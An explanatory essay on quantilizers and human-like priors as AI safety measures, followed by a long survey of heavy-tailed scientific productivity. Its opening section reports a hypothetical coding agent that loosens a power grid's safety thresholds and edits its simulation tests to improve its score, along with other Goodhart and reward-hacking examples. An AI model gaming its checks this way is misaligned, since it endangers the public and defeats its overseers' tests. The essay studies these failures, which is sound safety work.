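# The heavy-tailed distribution of scientific output and what a human-like prior contains

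## What a human-like prior is and why rare scientists matter to it

A human-like prior is a probability distribution over actions or texts, designed to match what people would produce. If one engineer in a hundred would answer a question by proposing a redesign, a good human-like prior gives that answer a probability of about 1 percent. Designers usually build one by training a model on records of human behaviour. Some AI safety researchers propose using it to limit a system's search for good actions to those a person might plausibly take.

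How much this restraint limits a system depends on how achievement is spread among people. A few scientists and inventors account for a large share of high-impact research, so a system that behaves like people in general will seldom behave like those few. It might still be able to do their kind of work, but perhaps only by losing much of the safety that staying close to people was meant to provide.

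### Why anyone wants the restraint

An AI system usually pursues a goal that its designers wrote down or estimated from data, and the goal is nearly always a little wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores better when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also has to pass periodic simulation tests, so it edits the simulator. Its score improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. An agent acting at random would have done little damage, since it could hardly get a code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed goal about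 outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) provide smaller-scale experimental evidence in *Goodhart in the Planner*, where a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips by eye, and a model trained on those judgements scored the arm's possible movements. Where the researcher expressed a preference, it agreed with the true ranking about 98 percent of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner searched gently for high-scoring movements, but in none when it searched hard. A policy that copied ten scripted demonstrations, which the planner used as its starting point, opened it in 10 runs out of 10. Search did better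 than copying when the scorer was perfect, so the failures came from the scorer's errors and how hard the planner exploited them.

This pattern is called Goodhart's law. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that optimizing an approximate objective also improves the real one at first, but eventually the correlation between them breaks down and further optimization makes things worse.

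*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, and the third output has so much of that feature that it scores highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the first two. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a maximizer always produces the rare one, which is the least acceptable of the three.

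If the problems arise in situations that are rare under the baseline, the obvious remedy is to stay near the baseline. Marklund and colleagues list this among their mitigations and show that, under mild conditions, some restrained amount of optimization does better than none. But they also point out that very capable AI is promising because it could do things people do not know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that restraining its capability limits this too.

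### Copying people

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of what people did, so nobody has to write down a goal. Training adjusts the system until it gives high probability to the action a person took in each situation.

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are then adjusted slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Bengio and colleagues stress that the text comes from almost every kind of writer and that the context determines which kind the model continues. The "human" in a human-like prior is therefore not a particular person. People deceive each other and seek power, so an imitation of them may not be harmless. With fast search, good tools and many parallel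 instances, it could exceed human abilities while keeping human faults.

To produce text, the system draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, sharpens or flattens those probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, three continuations with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent at T = 1 would have probabilities of roughly 91, 7 and 2 percent at T = 0.5, and roughly 52, 28 and 20 percent at T = 2. Unusual continuations therefore become more likely as the temperature rises, whether they are brilliant or nonsensical, so a system needs some way of ranking its candidates to favour the good ones.

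### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed such a system in 2015. The system, called a quantilizer, draws candidate actions from a base distribution, ranks them by a stated goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's article, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which is a human-like prior. With q = 1, the quantilizer just imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

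Suppose a hospital's managers want a shorter waiting list and would choose each of ten plans equally often. The plans score 1 through 10 on the stated goal. The plan that scores 10 removes every patient who fails to answer a letter, which causes 10 points of harm that the goal doesn't count. The other nine plans have no hidden harm, so the average under the base distribution is 1 point. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the two best-scoring plans and chooses between them with equal probability.

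| q | Plans kept | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | top five | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | top two | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | top one | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With these invented numbers a mild selection beats copying the managers, and a hard one wipes out the whole gain.

At q = 0.2, each surviving plan's probability rises from 10 percent to 50 percent, a factor of five, or 1/q. In general, a quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

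The guarantee follows in one line. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and C(a) for its hidden cost, which for now is never negative. Let k be the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Since P(a) is at most D(a)/q,

Σ P(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = k/q.

The average cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most ten times that of acting on the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. The hospital example reaches this limit in every row because the plan with the highest score carries all of the hidden cost. The bound is useful because designers don't need to know which actions carry the cost. They only have to believe that ordinary behaviour is not too costly on average. Taylor also showed that no other strategy achieves a higher score on the stated goal under the same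 limit on how much the cost can be multiplied.

The k/q ceiling assumes that C(a) is never negative. A negative hidden cost is a hidden benefit, something good that the goal leaves out. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019), which also tests quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, works out what happens when such benefits exist. If no action has a hidden benefit larger than c, the ceiling rises from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. If hidden benefits have no cap, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

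The hospital example shows why. Suppose the lowest-scoring plan has a hidden benefit of 990 points and the top plan's hidden cost rises to 1,000. The average over all ten plans is still a cost of 1 point, so ordinary behaviour looks as safe as before. But a quantilizer with q = 0.2 discards the plan with the benefit and keeps the one with the cost, so its average hidden cost is now 500. A cap on hidden benefits seems to suit research poorly, because a project's best result may be something nobody thought to include in its goal.

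People may be fairly safe on average, but k describes only a model's estimate of their behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study the related practice of training language models towards a reward while penalizing them for drifting from a base model that only predicts text. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator must assign some probability to actions that its human demonstrators would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. An optimizer can then amplify that probability. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with this kind of penalty, its behaviour was bad, though not catastrophic.

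The same worry applies to a quantilizer, and it grows as q falls, because the far tail of a learned prior contains the model's errors as well as whatever rare human excellence it has learned. If people would never take some action but the model gives it a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q set to one in a million may take it every time.

The *Quantilization* page on the discussion forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is still useful here because it expresses "stay close to what people do" as a number.

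### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, so that a few cases make up much of the total. Two such distributions, the lognormal and the power law, come up often in the study of science. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal curve, which typically happens when many factors multiply together. In a power law, the number of cases of size x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

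Height is the standard contrast to citation counts. Men's heights can be modelled as normal, with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. The citation counts of scientific papers can be modelled as lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, or as a power law, where the number of papers with x citations falls as x to the power −3 above some minimum. These spreads are illustrative, but they give a fair idea of the difference.

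| Quantity | One case in a thousand exceeds | One case in a million exceeds | Share of the total held by the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, normal | 1.12 times the median | 1.19 times the median | 1.1 percent |
| Citations, lognormal | 22 times the median | 116 times the median | 9 percent |
| Citations, power law | 22 times the median | 707 times the median | 10 percent |

A system that never produced the largest values would miss very little when imitating the heights of randomly chosen men, but a lot when imitating citation counts. The two versions of the citation counts are almost the same at one paper in a thousand but differ by a factor of six at one in a million, so data on good papers may be little help in estimating how far the very best stand out.

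Errors can be heavy-tailed too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed systems that maximize a reward containing some error, with a penalty for moving away from a base model. They found that relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful if the error is light-tailed, but if it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they see no reason to count on this for future ones.

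In research, a candidate with an extraordinary score could be a great discovery or the result of a large scoring error. In the example with three outputs, the rare, highest-scoring one was a cheat. A great discovery would also be rare and score highest, and a quantilizer treats the two alike.

### Person, work or step

Suppose a safety problem or a disease needs the kind of work that one researcher in a million does. A system that reaches this work by selection alone may need a q of about one in a million, and the upper bound on its hidden harm is then a million times k, the ordinary amount. The actual harm could be far lower, but a bound that high gives little assurance.

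Whether q really has to be so small depends on what is rare.

The person might be what is rare. Perhaps one scientist in a million has the necessary ability, and most of her writing shows it. Then the main difficulty is getting the model to continue her kind of writing. If the right context can do that, the selection afterwards can be mild and q can stay large.

The work might be what is rare. Perhaps thousands of people could have written the decisive paper, and one paper in a million turns out to be decisive, largely by luck. In that case, imitating a better author helps little. The system has to generate and rank an enormous number of whole papers, and q really is about one in a million. The scientist and the work can also both be rare. If only one in a hundred papers by a one-in-a-million scientist is decisive, then only one in a hundred million papers by scientists in general is, assuming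 all scientists write the same number of papers.

Or it might be a single step. The work may be routine for any specialist except for one move that a specialist would make one time in a thousand. Selection at that point needs a q of only one in a thousand, provided the system can recognize the right move before the rest of the work exists to confirm it.

Harm is harder to limit when a task takes several unusual steps in a row. Ten steps that each have a probability of one in ten have a combined probability of one in ten billion. A quantilizer could choose them one at a time with q = 0.1, making each step up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution. These factors multiply, so the whole sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. The total hidden harm stays within ten times the ordinary level if each step can do harm only by itself, but the limit rises to ten billion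 times that level if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, the same as if the system had selected the entire sequence at once.

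## How unevenly scientific output and impact are spread

Most scientific authors publish very few papers, and a small minority publish a great many. Researchers have measured this since the 1920s, first by counting papers and later by counting citations. The results depend heavily on how they count co-authors and whom they consider a scientist.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka asked how many scientists write one paper, how many write two, and so on. He used two lists. The first covered authors whose names began with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a periodical that summarizes chemistry papers, and had 6,891 authors and 22,934 works. The second was the physicist Felix Auerbach's table of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, which had 1,325 authors and 3,398 works. Lotka credited a joint work only to its senior author.

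On both lists, the number of authors with x works was roughly proportional to 1/x^α, a power law. The exponent α was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Both are close to 2, so the result became known as the inverse-square law, or Lotka's law.

An exponent of 2 fixes the share of authors who write only one paper. Call that share C. Then C/4 of all authors write two papers, C/9 write three, and so on, and the shares have to add up to 1:

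C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 1.

The sum in brackets is π²/6, or about 1.645, so C is about 0.61. Of every 1,000 authors, about 608 write one paper, 152 write two, 68 write three and 38 write four. Among Lotka's chemists, 57.9 percent wrote one paper. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) instead gives 600, 250, 111 and 63, but these add up to more than 1,000. The quarter and the ninth are fractions of the one-paper group, not of all authors.

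Bensman and Smolinsky's main finding is that Lotka left out every chemist with more than 30 works and every physicist with more than 17 when he calculated his exponents. He excluded them because there were too few to give a smooth curve, though they had written about 17 percent of the chemistry works and 13 percent of the physics ones. One of them was the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, who had 346 works. Lotka plotted the remaining data with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where a power law is a straight line, and fitted a line by least squares. Statisticians now consider that method unreliable, since many other distributions also look fairly straight on such a plot.

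Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the full chemistry data by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. The exponent stayed close to Lotka's, at 1.97, but a power law with a cutoff fitted significantly better. The cutoff is an extra factor that halves the expected number of authors with every 40 additional papers, so very prolific authors are rarer than Lotka's law predicts. With nearly 7,000 authors, even a small misfit is statistically significant, and the largest gap between the curve and the data was at authors with one paper, not in the tail.

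Later data are consistent with this. Delabays and Tyloo (2020), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of the number of publications within scientific journals*, counted papers per author in 14 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. A pure power law did not fit the full counts for any of the journals. In most of them the tail was thinner than a power law's, probably because careers end and people can only write papers so fast. In some journals, though, a few authors published more than a power law would predict.

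Career length matters at the lower end too. Many one-paper authors are students who left research, or people whose other papers fall outside the years of the count. *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods* examines mathematical logic from 1874 to 1990 and finds that Lotka's pattern disappears when only authors with equally long careers are compared. This is one small field, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 61 percent as a measure of ability.

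### Price's square-root law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in the 1960s that the square root of the number of authors in a field gives the number of people who write half its papers. In a field of 100 authors, 10 people would write half the papers. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would, or 1 percent. If this were true, the fraction of authors who write half the papers would shrink as a field grew.

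The law follows from an inverse-square distribution. Let N be the number of authors. Leaving out constant factors, about N/x of them have at least x papers. Setting N/x equal to 1 gives the most prolific author about N papers, and the author in place r has about N/r. The top r authors together have

N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r) ≈ N ln r

papers, and all N authors together have about N ln N. The share of the top r is therefore ln r / ln N, which equals one half when r = √N. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, obtained this formula from a model in which each success makes another more likely, but the arithmetic is the same whatever produced the distribution.

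The weak point is the most prolific author, who in a field of 10,000 people needs about 10,000 papers.

The result also depends on the exponent being exactly 2. If it is 3, the author ranked r has about √(N/r) papers, and the top r authors hold a share of √(r/N). Half of the papers then come from a quarter of the authors, however large the field is. If the exponent is 1.5, the number of papers falls off as 1/r², and the top author alone has about 61 percent of them. In general, half of the output comes from a fixed fraction of authors when the exponent is above 2, and from a fixed small number of authors when it is below 2. Egghe (1987), in *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka*, worked out how the share also depends on the average number of papers per author.

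Price knew that real tails fall more steeply than the inverse-square law predicts. He thought an exponent of about 2.7 suited the most prolific authors better. With a million authors, that exponent gives a maximum of about 3,400 papers, not far from the record he knew of, 3,904 by the entomologist T.D.A. Cockerell.

Lotka's data on chemists are far from fitting the square-root law, which predicts that 83 of the 6,891 chemists wrote half of the works. Those with more than 30 works wrote 3,818 in total. Adding another 83 chemists with 30 works each would bring the total to 6,308, or 28 percent of all the works, so the top 83 must have written less than that.

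### Curves and shares

A power law and a lognormal differ most in the rarest cases, as the earlier comparison of citation counts showed, and those are also the cases with the least data.

On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downwards, but a wide lognormal bends slowly. If the standard deviation is 2 in the natural logarithm, the curve's downward slope is about 1.6 at ten times the median and about 2.2 at a hundred times the median. Anyone who plotted a few hundred scattered points from that range could easily fit a straight line and report a power law with an exponent of 1.9. Only the cases farther out would reveal the mistake, and there are so few of them that chance can shift them a long way.

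In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviewed studies of performance in many occupations. It says that many papers fail to distinguish correctly between power-law and lognormal distributions, and that the lognormal usually fits better if either does. It recommends instead measuring the share of the total that comes from the top 1 or 10 percent.

The share of total output produced by the top 1 percent of authors is a safer measure because it doesn't require fitting a curve. If everyone produced the same amount, the share would be 1 percent. It depends on who is in the population, and in a small population it can depend on two or three people. It also gives no information about events rarer than any in the data, so it can't show how often a one-in-a-million researcher or paper occurs.

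### Measured concentration

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) has the largest count, with 15,153,100 scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 in Scopus, a database of scientific publications. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1 percent, published in every one of the 16 years. This group were authors on 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

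In these percentages, a paper with ten authors counts towards the core's share even if only one of them belongs to the core and did very little of the work. Counting every author's name on every paper is fairer. Ioannidis and colleagues report that core members averaged 122.7 papers each and everyone else 4.9, so the core supplied about 20 percent of all the names on papers. That is still twenty times its share of the population, but less than half of 41.7 percent.

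Large teams inflate the 87.1 percent figure for highly cited papers even more. If 20 percent of names belong to the core, a team of nine picked at random from all the names has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of including at least one core member. Real teams don't form at random, and the highly cited papers may have had fewer than nine authors. But the 87.1 percent alone isn't enough to show that the core did most of the important work.

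Even for the core, a highly cited paper was a rare event. Overall, about one paper in 8,100 passed 1,000 citations. Among papers with a core author it was one in 3,900, and among the rest it was one in 36,500. The contrast between the last two numbers is large, but the core was already on so many papers that choosing only its papers roughly doubles the chance of finding a highly cited one. A human-like prior that learns from scientific papers is in a similar position. It learns from each author roughly in proportion to how much that author wrote, so prolific scientists have much more weight in it than their numbers suggest. Getting it to write only like them would help less than one might expect. (The counts stopped at the end of 2011, so the newest papers had little time to collect citations, and the true rates are somewhat higher.)

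Other studies rank scientists directly. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, report from their earlier work that the top 10 percent of scientists produced about half of Polish research output, a share that stayed the same for three decades. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, found that the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of scientists rose from 2000 to 2015, using about 26 million articles by 4 million authors in the natural and medical sciences.

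In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (October 2026) collected Google Scholar citation counts for scientists at eight universities. They kept only people with at least 500 citations, mostly to exclude students and junior researchers, and subtracted 500 from each person's total. At Princeton, the cutoff removed more than half of the scientists with any citations. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (October 2026) studied computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. There were about 308,600 authors in 2025, and 2,512 of them earned more than four papers' worth of credit each.

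| Output | Group | Group's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on papers, all fields, 1996–2011 | the 1 percent who published every year | about 20 percent | calculated from Ioannidis and colleagues |
| Research output, Poland, 1992–2021 | top 1 percent | about 10 percent | Kwiek and Roszka |
| Computer science preprints, 2025, credit divided | top 0.8 percent | about 11 percent | calculated from Li and colleagues |
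| Citations, natural and medical sciences, 2015 | most-cited 1 percent | 21 percent | Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, on Nielsen and Andersen |
| Citations within each of eight universities, 2026 | most-cited 1 percent | 14 to 30 percent | Frahm and Shepelyansky |

The populations differ too much for exact comparison, but citations look more concentrated than papers. A 10 to 20 percent share of papers for the top 1 percent of authors is far below what Price's law predicts. Under that law, fewer than 1 percent of authors would write half of the papers in any population larger than 10,000.

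Citations are just as uneven within a single career. Frahm and Shepelyansky also looked at 15 Nobel laureates and found that, on average, the most-cited 1 percent of a laureate's papers received 30 percent of that laureate's citations. For Einstein it was 40 percent, which came from about five of his 498 papers.

Larger teams make it hard to tell whether concentration is rising. Li and colleagues found that the average computer scientist appeared on 53 percent more papers a year in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2012. But the average team grew by 80 percent over the same period, so output per author fell by 15 percent when credit for each paper was divided among its co-authors. Even with divided credit, differences between authors widened sharply from 2021 to 2025. A researcher on the 2021 study, quoted by Aarhus University, thinks large teams could have contributed to the rise in citation concentration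 but says nobody has established the link.

Particle physics is the extreme case. Delabays and Tyloo found unexpected bumps in the distribution of papers per author for two physics journals, where large groups of authors had almost the same number of papers. These authors were members of ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the CERN laboratory that each list thousands of scientists as authors. A typical ATLAS member had about 66 papers in one journal and 104 in the other. Giving each author full credit for every paper makes all of these scientists look prolific.

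These figures provide little information about inventors. Ioannidis and colleagues left out patents, and company researchers made up only 1.5 percent of a random sample of the core, compared with 6.5 percent of a sample of everyone else. Companies often care more about products than papers, so an important inventor may hardly appear in these figures. Commercial value can be far more concentrated than citations. 80,000 Hours reports that about 1 percent of founders held 80 percent of the equity value in a sample of startups from the investor Y Combinator. But a company's value depends on much besides its inventions.

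### Papers, citations and importance

A count of papers gives a minor correction the same weight as a major discovery, and it misses work that appears in books, patents or software. Dividing the credit among co-authors removes the worst exaggeration, and Price recommended it, according to *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. But an equal division is only a guess about who did what, and it gives the person who had the idea the same credit as the person who ran one of the tests.

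Citations measure how much other authors used a paper, or at least mentioned it. They also depend on the field, since some fields have longer reference lists than others. Crespo, Li and Ruiz-Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, estimated that such differences between 22 broad fields account for 14 percent of the inequality in citations among 4.4 million articles, so most of the inequality is within fields. Correcting for field leaves other distortions. Kwiek and Roszka note that citations also reflect the prestige of the journal and the reputation of the author. Nationality seems to matter too. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared the text of nearly 20 million papers with their citations and found that leading countries get more citations than others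 doing similar research.

80,000 Hours points out that citation counts could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability were not, because a well-known paper attracts further citations. A scientist with ten times as many citations as another isn't necessarily ten times as able.

A tenfold difference in citations also does not imply a tenfold difference in importance. The most-cited paper in the data Price used was a 1951 article by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on a method for measuring protein in a sample. It had 29,655 citations from 1961 to 1972, while the runner-up had 6,281. The method was extremely useful, and everyone who used it cited the article, but few scientists would call it the most important discovery of its time. In September 2026, Einstein had 200,742 citations on Google Scholar, while Konstantin Novoselov, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the material graphene, had 458,485.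 Novoselov works in a much larger scientific community, and physicists can use Einstein's theories without citing him.

Importance has no agreed unit. Discoveries would rank differently by how much later work depended on them, how many lives they saved, or how long others would have taken to find them. Expert judgement is the usual substitute, and Lotka used a form of it. He chose Auerbach's table because it listed only outstanding contributions, and he hoped it would account for quality as well as volume. The physicists' exponent was slightly higher than the chemists', so the tail was a little thinner, but most of the unevenness remained. The two lists cover different sciences and periods, so the small gap between them may have nothing to do with quality. Lotka also counted every entry in Auerbach's table as one, however much it had changed physics.

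## How modest differences between researchers become large ones in output

Large differences in scientific output can come from small differences between people, or even from none. When a paper depends on several skills at once, their effects multiply. An early success can bring money and attention that make the next one easier. Either process can produce a heavy tail, but the two have very different consequences for a system that imitates researchers.

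### Shockley's chain of steps

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley published counts of papers and patents by researchers at several laboratories and universities. Their output roughly followed a lognormal distribution, with most people producing little and a few producing a great deal. One of his explanations was that a researcher must clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The ecologist Brian McGill lists them in a blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, using criticism well, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal requires.

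If p₁ is a researcher's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, the rate of producing papers is proportional to

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

A product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal, because its logarithm is a sum of independent terms and so is roughly normal. With only eight factors, the approximation is less accurate, especially in the tail.

Someone who is 50 percent better than average at each of the eight steps produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times the average output. Someone who is two-thirds as good as average at each step produces about a twenty-sixth of the average, so the first person produces more than 600 times as much as the second. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on Gwern.net, simulates this with random variation at each step and gets the same 26-fold average over 100,000 runs.

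One very weak step can cancel out a researcher's strengths at the others. Someone who is twice as good as average at seven steps but only a hundredth as good as average at the eighth produces just 1.3 times the average output. McGill concludes that being moderately good at everything is better than being great at some steps and terrible at others. Several readers replied that a collaborator can take over the weak step, which may help explain why some people's names are on so many papers.

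### Zener's capped factors

If a typical researcher clears a hurdle four times in five, nobody can be 50 percent better at it, because a probability can't exceed 1. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, by the physicist Clarence Zener (1968), builds this kind of limit into the model. It treats output as the product of n independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and a fixed maximum. Each factor averages half its maximum, so the highest possible output is 2ⁿ times the average.

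Zener tried this on Shockley's data from the Los Alamos laboratory, where 161 researchers had written 258 papers in four years and more than a third had written none. Three factors fitted well and gave a maximum of eight times the average, or about 13 papers. He identified the factors as curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, the qualities he had told students for years that research demands. He could not get these identities from the data, which can only suggest how many factors there are.

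Fitting the data for two larger groups took more factors. Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, reports that seven factors fitted E. W. Rice's data on 1,539 members of a clinical chemists' association, and that eight were needed for Lotka's chemists. His explanation is that people in one laboratory share the same surroundings, while members of an association also differ in their time, facilities, technical help and colleagues. Lotka's chemists also differed in how much of their work *Chemical Abstracts* covered. This explanation is plausible, but he worked it out after seeing the numbers.

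On both datasets Zener's curve fitted better than a lognormal or a power law. In Lotka's data it describes very productive chemists well, but it fits less well for the most prolific one, Emil Abderhalden. Everyone on that list had at least one paper, so Zener counted additional papers. The average author had 2.32 and Abderhalden had 345, a ratio of 149. The number of factors is the smallest n for which 2ⁿ exceeds this ratio, so there are eight factors. There would have been seven if Abderhalden had written 290 works instead of 346. Under the fitted curve, the most prolific of 6,891 authors would typically have about 150 additional papers, and the chance of anyone reaching 345 is only about one in a thousand.

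Zener's assumptions also suggest how common the researcher with 26 times the average output might be. People in the upper half of a factor's range are, on average, 50 percent above its mean. With eight independent factors, one person in 256 is in the upper half on all of them, and these people average 26 times the mean output, so 0.4 percent of researchers do 10 percent of the work. With 20 factors, about one person in a million is in the upper half on all of them, and these people average about 3,300 times the mean output. (Zener gives 2,800 times and one person in two million for the same example.) None of their individual abilities has to be rare. But Zener thought independence was his most doubtful assumption, and if good skills tend to go together, such people are more common than these figures suggest.

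### Success that breeds success

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and how that credit brings them resources for further work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have will be given more. Price later formulated the effect mathematically as cumulative advantage.

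A short calculation shows that it can produce a power law among people of equal ability. Suppose each new paper in a field comes from a newcomer with probability a. Otherwise it comes from an existing author, and an author's chance of being the one is proportional to the number of papers he or she already has. When the field has t papers, an author with k of them writes the next one with probability (1 − a)k/t. On average, then,

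dk/dt = (1 − a)k/t, which gives k = (t/s)^(1 − a)

for an author whose first paper was number s in the field. Such an author has at least x papers if s is no more than t·x^(−1/(1 − a)). Newcomers arrive at a steady rate, so the fraction of authors with at least x papers is x^(−1/(1 − a)), which is a power law. The number with exactly x papers falls with an exponent of 1 + 1/(1 − a), close to Lotka's 2 if newcomers are rare.

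With a = 0.1 and 10,000 papers in the field, a researcher whose first paper was the field's tenth would now have about 500 papers, while an equally able researcher whose first paper was the 5,000th would have about two.

Lotka's list of chemists had about three authors for every ten works, so a is about 0.3. An exact version of the calculation predicts that 1/(2 − a), or 59 percent, of authors have a single paper. The real share was 57.9 percent. The model matches this share closely even though it assumes that no researcher is better than another, but Zener found that a similar model by the economist Herbert Simon poorly fitted the most prolific authors in the same data.

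### Comparing winners with near-winners

People who have succeeded before usually succeed again, but that would also happen if they were more able to begin with. To measure how much one success leads to the next, researchers need cases where something close to chance decided which of several equally able people succeeded.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found such cases in the Netherlands, where the national research council awards early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a cutoff gets a grant. Scores near the cutoff are almost identical, so luck largely decides which of those applicants win. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

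Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Part of the reason is that more of the winners applied, 59 percent against 40 percent. But the winners who applied also succeeded more often, 44 percent against 25 percent. After eight years the winners had collected over twice as much in later grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers.

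Winning the grant led to more grants and better jobs, but publications and citations showed no measurable jump at the funding cutoff. This is strong evidence that winning funding leads to more funding in the Dutch system, but it counts somewhat against the idea that the same feedback produces the heavy tail in papers. A single grant is a limited test, though, and a famous scientist's advantages are much larger.

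The effect on later funding also seems to be smaller elsewhere. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26 percent of funded early-career applicants later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of unfunded ones. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall gap therefore reflects differences that already existed between the applicants. The rest arose mainly because winners applied again more often, since reviewers didn't score them any higher.

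Attention is easier to study by experiment than careers are. Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an online market for songs by unknown bands and showed only some visitors how often others had downloaded each song. Those visitors tended to pick songs that were already popular. Citations could easily work in a similar way, though scientists also cite papers for reasons other than popularity.

### Telling the explanations apart

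The shape of the overall distribution is weak evidence for choosing between multiplication and cumulative advantage, because both can give similar curves over most of the range. A better test is to compare people who started at the same time. In the model of equally able authors, those who enter together end up with fairly similar output, and the top 1 percent of them hold at most about 6 percent of the papers. In Zener's model with eight factors, 0.4 percent of people hold 10 percent of the papers even if everyone started on the same day. In mathematical logic, Lotka's pattern disappears among authors with equally long careers. This slightly favours cumulative advantage, but it could also mean only that longer careers contain more papers.

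Other studies compare occupations. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the top 1 percent account for between 4 and over 80 percent of the total in fields with heavy tails. In *Cumulative Advantage*, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) asked which working conditions go with heavier tails. They collected 229 datasets with 633,876 observations of researchers, entertainers, politicians, athletes, salespeople and factory workers. They rated each dataset on five conditions and fitted a power law to it, where a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

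| Condition | Correlation with a heavier tail |
|---|---|
| Past output makes further output cheaper | 0.28 |
| A few people can take resources that others need | 0.31 |
| Workers decide how to do the job | 0.22 |
| The job is mentally complex | 0.07, not significant |
| The measure of output has a low ceiling | −0.23 |

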